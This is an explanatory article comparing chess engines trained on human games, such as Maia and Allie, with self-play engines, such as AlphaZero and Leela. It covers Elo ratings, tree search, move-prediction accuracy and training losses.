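# Chess engines trained on human games and by self-play: what they show about surpassing human judgment

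## Chess strength, chess networks and what counts as judgment

A chess engine is a program that chooses chess moves. The best engines have been stronger than any person for about twenty years, and the leading ones now rely on neural networks trained on millions of example positions. An imitation model learns from human games to predict the moves that people played. A self-play engine starts with only the rules and learns from games against itself.

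Chess engines trained on human games and those trained by self-play can use almost the same network, so chess offers an unusually clean comparison between learning from people and learning without them. This comparison is relevant to a claim that applies well beyond chess, that training on human data limits a system's performance however much data or computing it gets.

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, *Chessformer*, 2026). Engines had surpassed all human players by 2005, according to the University of Toronto CSSLab, a research group that studies human and machine play. Deep Blue and its early successors judged positions by rules that programmers wrote by hand. In 2017 DeepMind described AlphaZero, an engine trained by self-play, and in January 2018 volunteers announced an open-source counterpart,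 Leela Chess Zero, according to the Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero*. The Toronto group and its collaborators then trained a model with AlphaZero's design to imitate human play, using human games, and released it as Maia in 2020.

### Ratings and their pitfalls

Players and programs alike get their strength expressed as an Elo rating, after Arpad Elo, who devised the system. Only differences between ratings carry meaning. For a player rated d points above an opponent,

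expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw one half and a loss 0. Equal ratings give 0.5. A lead of 200 points gives 0.76, and a lead of 400 gives 0.91, or odds of ten to one. The regulations that FIDE (2023), the international chess federation, approved for its own ratings use a printed table, which has 0.92 for 400 points; an older handbook page, FIDE's *Some comments on the Rating system*, describes the formula as a close approximation to such tables. An expected score is not a chance of winning. A score of 0.76 over a hundred games could be 76 wins and 24 losses, or 52 wins and 48 draws.

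After each event, a player's rating changes by K × (actual score − expected score). FIDE sets K at 40 for newcomers, 20 for most players below 2400 and 10 for anyone who has reached 2400. Someone with K = 20 who beats an opponent rated 200 points higher gains about 15 points.

This arithmetic doesn't fix a zero point, so adding 500 to everyone's rating leaves every prediction unchanged. Each pool of players therefore needs an anchor, and the anchors differ. The online site Lichess starts newcomers at 1500 and uses Glicko-2, a successor to Elo, while FIDE calculates a newcomer's first rating from results against rated opponents. Lichess' *Chess rating systems* warns against comparing ratings across sites. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports how one program performed in a set of fast games against titled players, using several rating lists for the same games.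 The program performed at 2614 measured against its opponents' FIDE ratings for slow chess. Against their ratings for fast chess, it performed at 2582 on FIDE's list, 2860 on Lichess and 3036 on Chess.com, a range of 454 points.

Engine rating lists are even further from human ratings, since engines mostly play each other. The Swedish association SSDF noted that such games give ratings valid only among computers, and used several hundred games between computers and people to set the level of its list. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, it still had to subtract 100 points from every computer's rating in 2000 because the top of the list was too high compared with humans. Subtracting a constant may not be enough. The Computer Chess Index (2026), which runs some of its engines on Lichess, fitted a line on which a 100-point difference between engines corresponds to only about 55 points on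 Lichess.

The Elo formula also fits human and engine games differently. The biostatistician Berg, in *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, tested it on about 2.1 million games between people rated 2000 or more and nearly 100,000 games between engines rated above 2900. White, who moves first, did better than predicted in both, by the equivalent of 35 rating points in the human games and 39 in the engine games. But lower-rated humans scored more than the formula predicted, while lower-rated engines scored less.

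Comparisons between engine and human ratings deserve suspicion. In March 2026, for example, TechSpot stated that Stockfish, the leading open-source engine, plays at about 3653, nearly 800 points above the peak of Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player. Carlsen's peak of 2882 comes from FIDE's list, but the engine's rating does not. If the two ratings were comparable, the gap would predict that Carlsen would score a little over one point in a hundred games against Stockfish. Stockfish's developers point out that checking this would require a person to play the engine long enough to get at least a handful of draws and wins, and they regard rating it on a human scale as almost impossible.

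### Policy, value, search and temperature

In a simple example position, White has a king on g1, a rook on a1 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on g8, a rook on e8 and pawns on a7, f7, g7 and h7. (Each square is named by its column letter and row number.) It is White's turn, and the rook can take the undefended pawn on a7. This loses at once, because Black's rook then moves to e1 and gives checkmate. White's own pawns block the king's escape, and the white rook no longer guards the back row. Moving the pawn from h2 to h3 instead gives the king a way out and keeps the threat to take on a7.

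Given a position, an AlphaZero-type network produces two outputs. The policy is a probability for each legal move. With invented numbers for illustration, it might be 0.60 for the capture, 0.25 for h2–h3 and a total of 0.15 for White's other seventeen moves. The value is an estimate of the game's outcome, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. Here it might be −0.1, since White is a pawn down.

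Search means examining future positions before choosing. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* sets out the method that AlphaZero and Leela use, Monte Carlo tree search. The program makes many "visits", each of which follows a path of moves from the current position to a new one, evaluates that position with the network, and passes the result back up the path. At every step it follows the move with the highest sum

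Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the average result of the move so far, P its policy probability, n the visits it has had, N the visits to the position it starts from, and c a constant. A move gets attention if it has done well, or if the policy likes it and the search has so far neglected it.

In the example, with c = 1 and untried moves counted as draws, the first visit goes to the capture. If the network returns 0 because material is level, the second visit goes there too, finds the checkmate and returns −1, which lowers the average to −0.5. The third visit goes to h2–h3 and returns −0.1. The capture now scores −0.5 + 0.60 × 2/3 = −0.1 and h2–h3 scores −0.1 + 0.25 × 2/2 = 0.15, so the next visit goes to h2–h3 again. When time runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits. A few visits of search are enough to stop the policy's preference for a losing move from doing harm.

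Stockfish instead searches moves and replies one half-move deeper at a time, assuming that each side picks its best move, so it needs to look only two half-moves ahead to see this mate. To search much deeper, it discards most branches. At a depth of 50, version 15.1 considered on average about 1.5 moves per half-move, while a typical position offers 20 to 40. As a result, it sometimes misses a short mate that a slower, exhaustive search would have found.

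A network can also choose moves directly from its policy, in which case its play depends on the temperature, T. At T = 1 the program samples from the full distribution, so it would take the pawn 60% of the time. At lower temperatures it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. The capture's share rises to about 85% at T = 0.5 and approaches 100% as T approaches zero. A low temperature removes rare, eccentric moves from a model's play, but it makes a mistake more frequent when that mistake is the model's most probable move, as it is in this position.

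### Scoring a move

Engines traditionally report an evaluation in centipawns, or hundredths of a pawn, but the unit has moved away from counting material. In Stockfish, an advantage of 100 centipawns now means a 50% chance of winning outright against an equally strong engine, under the conditions in which its developers test it. White's capture on a7, which gains a pawn but loses the game, shows why counting material is not enough.

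Centipawns are awkward for measuring mistakes because the same loss can mean very different things. Lichess converts them into a winning chance with a curve fitted to games among players rated 2300, which simplifies to

Win% = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × centipawns))

On Lichess' curve, a player whose position slips from 0 to −300 centipawns goes from a 50% chance of winning to about 25%. A player who slips from +900 to +600 goes from 96% to 90% and will probably still win. The curve has the same S-shape as Elo's, as notes from the University at Buffalo also point out. By the two formulas, a one-pawn advantage is worth about as much as a 64-point rating lead.

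Win-probability loss is how much a move lowers the mover's estimated chance of winning, compared with the best move available. No move can count as a gain on this measure, because even the best one only preserves the chance the position already offered. A blunder is a move with a large loss, but the threshold is a convention. Stockfish doesn't label moves as blunders; websites and researchers do, each using their own threshold. The measure also doesn't show how hard the best move was to find. An engine can calculate the loss from missing h2–h3 without indicating whether a beginner, or a master with ten seconds left, would have found it.

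### Three senses of judgment

To say that an engine surpasses human judgment can mean several things, and the evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Judgment in chess most often means choosing a move. In the example position, a player either takes the pawn or does not. This is the easiest sense of judgment to study because game records preserve millions of such choices. Move-matching accuracy measures how well a model reproduces them, as the share of positions in which the model's top move is the one the person played. Questions about this kind of judgment include whether an imitation model can outscore the players it learned from, whether one can get it to play better, and how engine moves differ from human ones.

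Evaluating a position is a separate skill from choosing a move. A player might correctly judge that Black stands better and still blunder on the next move. Game records are a poor guide to this kind of judgment because they contain results, not players' opinions of positions. A network whose value output is trained on human games learns who tended to win from similar positions, which depends on the mistakes both players made afterwards. To find out which part of human data limits a program's strength, researchers have to distinguish the possible effect of copying poor moves from that of learning misleading estimates of the outcome.

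Judgment can also mean approving of a move that someone else has chosen, as when a player is shown h2–h3 and asked whether it is good. People can often recognise a good move that they would not have found, and they can also reject a sound one because it looks ugly or pointless. Game databases contain moves and results but not these verdicts, so researchers have to ask people for them. They need the verdicts to study what people value in play and whether people can assess or learn from a move beyond their own ability.

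### Engines against the best players in 2026

Chess engines have long been better than humans at choosing moves. According to its release notes, Stockfish 18 is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware, and Stockfish 19 gained up to 44 points in tests against it. Magnus Carlsen, still first in the world in 2026, has a FIDE rating of 2840, according to ChessStats' *Carlsen, Magnus*. An even match would show little, so the informative games are now those in which the engine starts with pieces missing.

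Leela's volunteers run versions with networks and settings adapted to such handicaps. In *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (July 2025), the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who operates these versions, reports that Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's leading players, lost a fast match 14 to 2 with an extra knight and another 9.5 to 4.5 with an extra rook. More thinking time helps people a good deal. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) describes an event where club players and masters, rated up to 2463, had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move, while the program moved at blitz speed. Playing without a rook, the program won 18 games, drew 8 and lost 5. Kaufman estimates that at this pace a grandmaster rated about 2600 would score evenly against it if given an extra knight, which implies that the very best players would win with the same advantage.

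In a challenge that the Leela Chess Zero project described in March 2026, masters and grandmasters played more than 400 games against the program, which gave up its queen in return for a single knight. The time limit was three minutes a game plus one second a move. Only one player finished with a winning score. Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE rating for fast chess is above 2700, won by 20 points to 14.

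## Models that predict human moves

Unlike the engines that beat Xiong's colleagues, imitation models aim to predict human moves. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) introduced Maia, which was designed to answer "What move will a human at this skill level play?" rather than the usual question of which move a player should choose. The model receives a position and the players' ratings, and returns a probability for each legal move. A prediction is correct if it matches the move the person played, even if that move was bad.

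### What the training rewards

Training adjusts the network to reduce its cross-entropy loss,

L = −(1/N) × Σ log p(mᵢ | positionᵢ, ratingsᵢ)

where N is the number of positions, mᵢ is the move that the person played in position i, and p is the probability that the network gave to that move. If the network was certain of the move, the position adds nothing to the sum. If it gave the move 50%, the position adds 0.69, and if it gave the move 5%, 3.0.

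In the earlier example, White can win a pawn but gets checkmated for it. If 100 players with the same rating faced that position, 60 might take the pawn, 25 might play h2–h3 and 15 might play something else. A network that gives these three options 60%, 25% and 15% has an average loss of 0.94. A network that gives 90% to h2–h3, the sound move, 5% to the capture and 5% to all other moves combined has an average loss of 2.27. The loss is lowest when the probabilities match how often people choose each move. It doesn't depend on how good the moves are, so a network that corrects people's mistakes has a higher loss.

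*Otter* (Kumar S, 2026), which presents an imitation model for games of about 8 to 25 minutes, reports that such models predict too few blunders and attributes this to the rarity of blunders in the data. This fairly describes a model's top move, which is usually the most popular choice and therefore a sensible one, but it need not be true of the probabilities the model gives to all the moves. If one player in twenty makes a certain blunder, the loss is lowest when the network gives that blunder a probability of 5%.

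### From nine networks to one

Maia was trained on Lichess games and used no search. It predicted the move with the highest policy probability. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained nine networks, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900, and each was most accurate for players rated near those it was trained on. Weakened versions of Stockfish and Leela matched fewer moves and did not specialise by rating in this way. In a later test by Tang, Jiao and colleagues (*Maia-2*, 2024), the 1100 network matched 51.5% of moves by players rated up to 1600, but only 45.9% of moves by players rated above 2000. The 1900 network matched 48.5% and 53.2%, respectively.

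The nine separate networks make predictions that are inconsistent with one another. For example, they might predict that players rated 1300 find a certain move, players rated 1400 miss it, and players rated 1500 find it again. Maia-2 is a single network with skill conditioning, meaning that it takes both players' ratings as input. Tang and colleagues found that the probability of the correct move rose steadily with the player's rating in 1% of positions for the original Maia networks and 27% for Maia-2. This is a large improvement, but in most positions Maia-2's probability still dips somewhere along the rating scale.

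Maia-2 also takes only the current position as input, whereas Maia took the last six. The current position is in principle enough to choose a good move, but people follow plans, and their recent moves reveal those plans. Tang and colleagues expected earlier moves to have only a small effect on people's choices, but later work by Monroe and colleagues suggests a larger one. When they built Maia-3, they found that accuracy rose substantially if the model was also given the previous seven positions. Going back 31 positions brought no significant further gain.

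Kumar S reports an even stronger effect: adding the last 20 moves raised Otter's accuracy from 47.6% to 52.9%. This gain probably overstates the value of move history. In the first ten half-moves of a game, the full model, which also uses the clock, outperformed the board-only version by 12.6 points. The board shows most of what the players have done at that stage, so such a large gap suggests that the board-only version was a weak baseline.

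### Allie and thinking time

*Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a chess model designed like a language model, with moves in place of words. Allie is a transformer, the kind of network behind chatbots. The team started with the weights of OpenAI's GPT-2 and trained the model on 91 million Lichess blitz games, in which each player typically has three to five minutes for the whole game.

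Allie predicts the next move, how many seconds the person will think about it, and who will win. Its loss is the cross-entropy for the move plus the squared errors of the other two predictions. It treats resignation as another move. Its predicted thinking times had a 0.70 correlation with the real ones. *ChessMimic*, a project that trained separate models for each rating band, reports 0.41 under similar conditions.

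Allie can also search, using Monte Carlo tree search with a policy and value that it learned only from human games. The number of visits depends on the position:

visits = c × predicted thinking time, rounded down

The constant c is set so that the search averages 50 visits per move. If the average predicted time were five seconds, c would be 10, so an obvious recapture that takes a person one second would get 10 visits and a decision that takes 20 seconds would get 200. The search raised move-matching accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%, although it improved the prediction of moves by players rated 2300 or more.

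### How Maia-3 uses a rating

Maia-3, released in May 2026, is also a transformer, but it represents the board as 64 squares instead of a list of moves. Monroe and colleagues trained it on Lichess blitz games from January 2023 to July 2025, resampled so that every skill level had equal weight. For each square the network receives the piece standing there now and in the seven previous positions, together with two embeddings, one for each player's rating. An embedding is a list of numbers, here 128 of them. The one for a rating k is a mixture:

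e(k) = γ × e_weak + (1 − γ) × e_strong, with γ = (5000 − k) / 5000

Training adjusts two embeddings, e_weak for a rating of 0 and e_strong for a rating of 5000. A player rated 1500 gets 70% of e_weak and 30% of e_strong, while a player rated 1600 gets 68% and 32%.

Maia-3 represents a player's rating as a mixture of two embeddings, one for a rating of 0 and one for 5000. Similar ratings produce similar inputs, so games by players rated 1500 help the model predict the moves of players rated 1510, who may be few. The end points are extrapolations, since human ratings run from roughly 500 to 3000 and the network has no human games at 0 or 5000 to learn from. Allie uses the same method with end points at 500 and 3000. Tang and colleagues had preferred a separate embedding for each rating band, on the grounds that people's play does not change in a straight line with their rating. A model that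 mixes two embeddings can also represent such changes, because its later layers can respond to the mixture in complicated ways.

### The common test

Most comparisons of these models use 884,049 positions that Zhang and colleagues took from Lichess blitz games played in 2022. Monroe and colleagues report the results below. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and GPT-3.5 is a general-purpose language model from OpenAI.

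| Model | Parameters | Search | Move-matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-3 | 79 million | no | 57.1% |
| Allie with search | 355 million | yes | 55.9% |
| Allie without search | 355 million | no | 55.7% |
| Maia-3, smallest version | 5 million | no | 55.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 175 billion | no | 53.7% |
| Maia-2 | 23 million | no | 52.0% |
| Maia, using the network nearest to the player's rating | 92 million | no | 51.6% |

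Better design mattered more than size here, as the smallest Maia-3 model comes within half a percentage point of an Allie model 70 times larger. The test puts Maia-2 at a slight disadvantage because it was trained on slower games than those in the test. Maia-2 scored 53.25% on its own test set, but that score isn't directly comparable with the others.

The test leaves out the first ten half-moves of each game, five by each player, because players know many openings by heart. (Monroe and colleagues call these half-moves the first 10 moves.) It also leaves out moves by players with less than 30 seconds on the clock, because moves in time trouble can be close to random.

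In the newer results, opening moves were harder to predict than moves overall, even though players often memorise openings, and hurried moves were easier to predict than unhurried ones. Kumar S's full model matched 52.1% of the first ten half-moves and 55.2% of moves overall. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) tested a model that could not see the clock. It matched 54.2% of moves by players with more than half their time left, and 56.6% when less than a twentieth remained. Players usually run short of time late in the game, and endgame moves are easier to predict, which may explain the difference.

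### Why 100% is out of reach

In the example with 100 players, the best single guess is that White takes the pawn, and it is right 60% of the time. No model can do better without information that separates the 60 players from the other 40. If cases are grouped by the inputs the model receives, its highest possible accuracy is the share of players who choose the most popular move in each group, averaged over all cases. Earlier moves, the clock or a record of the player's past games can each raise this limit by distinguishing cases with the same board position.

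When Otter's first choice is wrong, the human move is usually still among its top few. Kumar S found the human move among Otter's top five choices in 91% of positions. Otter predicts weaker players less accurately, matching 49.5% of moves by players rated below 1100 and 57.4% of moves by players rated between 1900 and 1999.

Recent models may already be close to the limit of how well human moves in blitz can be predicted. In October 2026, Marcus compared Maia-3 with two newer models, Allie 2.0 and Chessbook-1, in *Spending 10 months building the most human-like chess bot*. Marcus built Chessbook-1, which plays the training games on a chess-learning site. Allie 2.0 succeeds Allie and handles every time control, according to the original model's code page, *Allie the Chess Bot* (ippolito-cmu).

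The comparison used 28,000 blitz positions from September 2026, after all three models' training data ended, and excluded time scrambles. Allie 2.0 matched 57.5% of moves and the other two matched 57.3% each, which is a statistical tie. Allie 2.0 has 5.6 billion parameters, about 70 times as many as Maia-3. Three models so different in size and design would probably not score the same if they could predict much more from the information they had. A shared shortage of data could also explain the tie, since Zhang and colleagues found that the number of available games limited the first Allie more than its size did.

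The models differ outside filtered blitz. On 30,000 random positions from games at all speeds, Allie 2.0 led by about a point at most rating levels, but Maia-3 was at a disadvantage because it had learned only from blitz.

### Predicting well and playing at the right strength

A model that predicts the moves of players rated 1500 does not necessarily play like someone rated 1500. Marcus gives the extreme example of a model that always assigns 95% probability to the right move and 5% to strange blunders. Its top move is always right, but if it plays by sampling from its policy, it blunders about twice in a 40-move game and gets through only 13% of such games without a blunder. Move-matching accuracy does not measure this problem because it counts only the top move.

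Marcus graded the three models from 0 to 100 on several abilities. For predicting moves, Allie 2.0 got 99, Chessbook-1 96 and Maia-3 85. For matching the strength of a given rating, Chessbook-1 got 81, Maia-3 56 and Allie 2.0 48. According to Marcus, Maia-3 plays too strongly at low ratings, while the strength of Allie 2.0 drifts at both ends of the rating scale. Marcus developed Chessbook-1 and chose how to measure strength, so the ranking needs independent confirmation.

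Zhang and colleagues had already found the gap between prediction and strength, without relying on Marcus' grades, in 7,483 blitz games that 2,412 people played on Lichess against several versions of the first Allie and a Maia baseline. Allie received its opponent's rating and was designed to play at that level. The researchers grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and measured the difference between Allie's performance rating and its opponents' average rating in each band.

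When Allie sampled moves from its policy at a temperature of one, its playing strength differed from its opponents' ratings by an average of 127 rating points. It was reasonably close against weak players but performed at only 2136 against opponents rated about 2500. With 50 visits of search for every move, the average gap fell to 80 points. When Allie instead searched more on moves where it predicted a human would think longer, the gap fell to 49, and it performed at 2528 against the 2500-rated group. Yet the versions with and without search differed by only 0.2 percentage points in how accurately they matched human moves.

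A plausible reason is that strong players check their intended move before playing it. Sampling from the policy occasionally produces a move that loses at once, and even a short search can find the refutation, as it did in the example with the rook. These moves have little effect on the model's accuracy, because they are rarely its top choice. Search was less useful against the weakest opponents, rated about 1100. Allie performed at 1134 against them without search and 1196 with adaptive search, so search made it slightly too strong.

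### Models that see the clock

Time pressure changes how strongly people play, and a model without clock data averages over players with plenty of time and players with almost none. To measure how much this hurts its predictions, Dziwniel and Lu took the network design of Maia-3 and added inputs for the time control, both players' remaining time and the pace of the last eight half-moves. They then trained two models with 23 million parameters on the same games, one with this information and one without.

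On nearly 1.5 million positions from May 2026, adding the clock as an input raised move-prediction accuracy by 0.73 points overall and by 2.45 points when the player had less than 5% of the starting time left. Kumar S found a larger overall gain of 2.4 points from giving Otter the clock and time control.

In positions where people really were that short of time, they blundered on 11.6% of moves. The model with a clock blundered on 11.4% of its sampled moves, and the model without one on 9.5%. Dziwniel and Lu then gave the model with a clock the same positions but false clock readings that showed plenty of time, and its blunder rate dropped to 9.0%. Only the clock readings had changed, so they must account for the difference. The result also supports the point about cross-entropy, that a model can reproduce people's blunders at nearly the right rate if it has the relevant information and samples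 from its policy.

A larger version, with 79 million parameters, beat Maia-3 on the same games from May 2026. The margin was small with the usual exclusions (57.9% against 57.5%), larger on all positions (56.8% against 55.5%), and reached 4.9 points in severe time trouble. The two models also differ in their training data and methods, so to isolate the effect of the clock, Dziwniel and Lu replaced each position's clock readings with those from a random position at the same time control. This removed 4.3 of the 4.9 points.

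They did not test Allie 2.0 or Chessbook-1, which also take clock time as input. For play in time scrambles, Marcus graded Allie 2.0 at 99, Chessbook-1 at 84 and Maia-3 at 57.

Clock information also helps a program move at a human pace. In severe time trouble, people took 1.2 seconds per move on average. Dziwniel and Lu's model with clock information predicted 1.3 seconds, while their model without it predicted 3.1, slow enough to reveal that a player is a bot. They have not yet tested whether opponents find the clock-aware model more human.

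## Engines that learn by playing themselves

Maia, Allie and their successors learn from games that people have played. A self-play engine has no such games, so it has to produce its own training examples, and those examples must be better than its current play or it would learn nothing from them. Search can supply them, because a network that examines a few hundred future positions usually finds better moves than its policy would pick alone. The engine can then train the policy to match the result of the search.

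DeepMind developed the method for the board game Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo began with human games. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which started from random play. Two months later, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a more general version that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

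### The training loop

For chess, AlphaZero's training works as follows:

1. The program fills the network with random numbers, so at first the policy and value contain no information about chess.
2. The program plays a game against itself. Before each move it runs a Monte Carlo tree search of 800 visits, then picks a move at random in proportion to the visits.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result, z. For each position in the game, z is 1 if the player to move went on to win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
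4. The program stores every position together with z and each move's share of the visits.
5. Training adjusts the network to bring its policy closer to the visit shares and its value closer to the result.
6. The program plays new games with the updated network, and the cycle continues from step 2.

The search in step 2 follows the selection rule given earlier, Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n). Training then reduces the loss

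(z − v)² − Σ π log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the value, v. In the second, π is a move's share of the visits, p is its policy probability, and the sum runs over all legal moves. This is the same cross-entropy that trains imitation models, except that the visit shares replace the move a person played. The last term discourages the network from memorising its examples. θ stands for all the network's parameters, and ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares. This c is a separate constant, which was 0.0001 in AlphaGo Zero.

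The rules of chess are the engine's only outside information. The network's first evaluations are noise, but a search that reaches checkmate returns the true result. The network can therefore learn to evaluate positions near the end of a game first, and later searches can use those evaluations to assess earlier positions.

The loop also needs some randomness, or the program would keep playing the same few games. Some of it comes from picking moves in proportion to how often the search visited them. The program also mixes random noise into the policy for the current position, with a weight of 25%, so that the search occasionally visits even a move with almost no probability. If the move is bad, the search soon drops it.

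### A worked example

Suppose a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and the policy gives them 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. (All the numbers here are invented.) Move A looks attractive but allows a strong reply, which the search discovers after a few visits. With c = 1, a search of 100 visits might end like this:

| Move | Policy | Visits | Average result | Selection score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.05 + 0.60 × 10/21 = 0.34 |
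| B | 0.30 | 75 | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.30 × 10/76 = 0.34 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | 0.17 | 0.17 + 0.10 × 10/6 = 0.34 |

The scores are level because the search always visits the move with the highest score, and each visit shrinks the second part of that move's score. B's score falls to the level of the others after 75 visits.

The policy's target is now 0.20 for A, 0.75 for B and 0.05 for C. Its cross-entropy against this target is 1.12, and the minimum, reached by matching the target exactly, is 0.69. The network computes a raw score for each move before converting the scores into probabilities, and training pushes each score in proportion to π − p, which is −0.40 for A, +0.45 for B and −0.05 for C. One example changes the network only slightly, because it uses the same parameters for every position, but the changes from millions of examples add up.

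C did better than A in the search but got fewer visits because the policy had given it a low probability. C's target probability is lower than its old one, but it has risen from a sixth of A's probability to a quarter. A good move that starts with a low probability may need several rounds of training to recover.

The network learns the value from the result of the game, which is a much noisier signal. A player can choose B, blunder 30 moves later and lose, and the network then receives −1 for a good position. This noise matters less over many games. If players in similar positions win 50% of the time, draw 30% and lose 20%, the average result is 0.3, and the squared error is lowest when the network predicts 0.3.

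When a similar position next arises, the policy favours B from the start. The search can then spend most of its visits on the replies to B and may find a problem that the first search was too short to reach. This training is a form of distillation, in which a network learns to reproduce the output of a stronger, slower system. Here the slower system is the network combined with search, so it improves whenever the network does.

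The process can also stall. Once the visit shares match the policy, training on them no longer changes the policy. This happens when the policy is right, but also when the search is too short to reveal its mistake. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off between short searches, which mostly repeat what the policy already prefers, and very long ones, which produce too few games. Braun's program began with 300 visits per move and worked up to 800.

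### AlphaZero against Stockfish

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, called TPUs, to generate the games and 64 newer ones to train the network. Generating the games on a single chip would have taken about five years. After four hours of training, AlphaZero was outperforming Stockfish in games at one second a move.

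Stockfish then had no neural network. It scored a position by adding up features that people had defined, such as material, pawn structure and king safety, with weights they had tuned partly by hand. Its match with AlphaZero therefore also tested whether self-play could replace decades of accumulated chess knowledge. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions per second, and AlphaZero about 80,000.

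In a 100-game match against Stockfish 8 that Silver and colleagues reported in 2017, AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. It had White in 25 of its wins and Black in 3. Each side had one minute per move. AlphaZero ran on four TPUs, and Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads with one gigabyte of memory for storing positions it had already analysed.

Stockfish's supporters objected to these conditions. *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)*, posted by Pineta, reproduces comments by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Romstad pointed out that Stockfish normally decides when to spend extra time on a critical move, which it couldn't do with a fixed minute per move. The version was also a year old, and its developers had never tested it much with so many threads. In *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, Hikaru Nakamura called the match "dishonest"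 because Stockfish had no opening book, a stored collection of good first moves. He still expected AlphaZero to win, but by a smaller margin.

The 2017 paper also reports 1,200 other games between the two programs, 100 from each of the 12 openings most popular among people. AlphaZero won 290, drew 886 and lost 24, a score of 61%, compared with 64% in the main match. A reasonable start therefore didn't help Stockfish much, but these games gave it only the first few moves of an opening, not the full book that Nakamura had in mind.

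DeepMind published a larger test in December 2018. *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* reports that an updated AlphaZero won 155 games against Stockfish 8, lost 6 and drew 839. This time each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds a move, which let Stockfish manage its own time. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Stockfish ran on 44 threads with 32 gigabytes of memory, the settings it had used in a major engine tournament, and could look up the solutions to endings with up to six pieces. AlphaZero also played Brainfish, a Stockfish variant with an opening book, and a version close to Stockfish 9.

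These changes addressed most of the objections, and they also reduced AlphaZero's margin. Its score corresponds to a lead of 100 Elo points in the first match and 52 in the second. The hardware remained hard to compare, because Stockfish couldn't use TPUs and AlphaZero depended on them. But a program that had never seen a human game had clearly beaten a leading engine built on human chess knowledge.

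### Leela, Stockfish and cheaper self-play

Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, started Leela Chess Zero to reproduce AlphaZero's method with volunteers' computers. Each computer downloads the latest network, has it play games against itself, and uploads the games to a server, which uses them to train the next network. Leela first entered the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), where the two best programs meet in a 100-game final, in April 2018. According to the Chessprogramming wiki, Leela lost the final to Stockfish by one point in early 2019, beat it by 53.5 to 46.5 that May and by 52.5 to 47.5 in April 2020, and then lost the next final to it.

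Haque, Wei and Müller state in *On the Road to Perfection?* that Leela passed AlphaZero's published strength in 2020. Since 2022 Leela has used transformers instead of the image-recognition type of network that AlphaZero used. At the time of the study, its tournament networks were distilled, meaning that they learned from the games of other Leela networks.

Stockfish has used a neural network to evaluate positions since 2020. According to the acknowledgements accompanying its code, its networks learned from data provided by the Leela project. Stockfish's evaluation therefore now comes largely from self-play too, though people wrote and tuned its search rules.

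The Leela project also has a network trained on human games, from a database called KingBase. The forum thread *LCZero update*, from March 2018, describes an early trial of training on human games as a test of whether the software worked. One contributor wrote that the self-play network was quickly approaching the strength of the KingBase network, but gave no rating for it. Another estimated that the self-play network's own rating of about 3100, on a scale that started with random play, was equivalent to about 1050 on an ordinary scale. If both were right, the KingBase network was not very strong. It was also very small, so its weakness is little evidence of the limits of human data.

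Self-play has become much cheaper since AlphaZero. Braun trained a chess network from random weights in two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors, using 3.25 million games. The network has 6.3 million parameters, about as many as the smallest Maia-3. Braun tested it against Stockfish 13 with fixed limits on Stockfish's search, and used a published calibration of those limits to estimate ratings:

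| Searches per move | Estimated rating |
|---|---|
| none (policy only) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

These are engine ratings, so comparing them with human players would be unreliable, but the rows can be compared with each other. The same network gains almost 1,600 points from search. The first hundred searches account for half of that, and each further tenfold increase adds less than the one before. AlphaGo Zero had a similar gap in Go, where it was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without. A self-play engine's strength therefore comes from search both in training, when search provides the targets, and during play.

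### What people still decide

AlphaZero learned without human games, but its designers still gave it some knowledge of chess, which Silver and colleagues list. The program had the complete rules, which it used to generate legal moves, look ahead and score finished games. Its inputs and outputs matched the layout of the board and the ways pieces move. The designers also set the amount of random noise according to the typical number of legal moves, and declared very long games drawn.

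AlphaGo Zero also benefited from the symmetry of Go. Rotating or reflecting the board does not change the meaning of a position, so the program could turn each position into eight training examples. Chess lacks this symmetry because pawns move in one direction and castling differs between the two sides. AlphaZero did not use this technique in any of its three games.

People also chose the network design, the number of visits, the learning rate and the loss function. For AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind took the network design from image recognition and tuned the search settings automatically. Apart from the exploration noise, AlphaZero used the same settings for chess, shogi and Go, so its success in chess did not depend on tuning those settings for chess.

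Braun's program relies on many design choices to make self-play efficient. About half of its games begin after a short random opening, and the rest begin from stored positions that still have interesting alternatives to explore. Training uses positions more often if the search results differed greatly from the policy. The network also learns to predict how long the game will last and what the search will favor on the next move. Braun tried several other plausible changes, but they did not make the program stronger.

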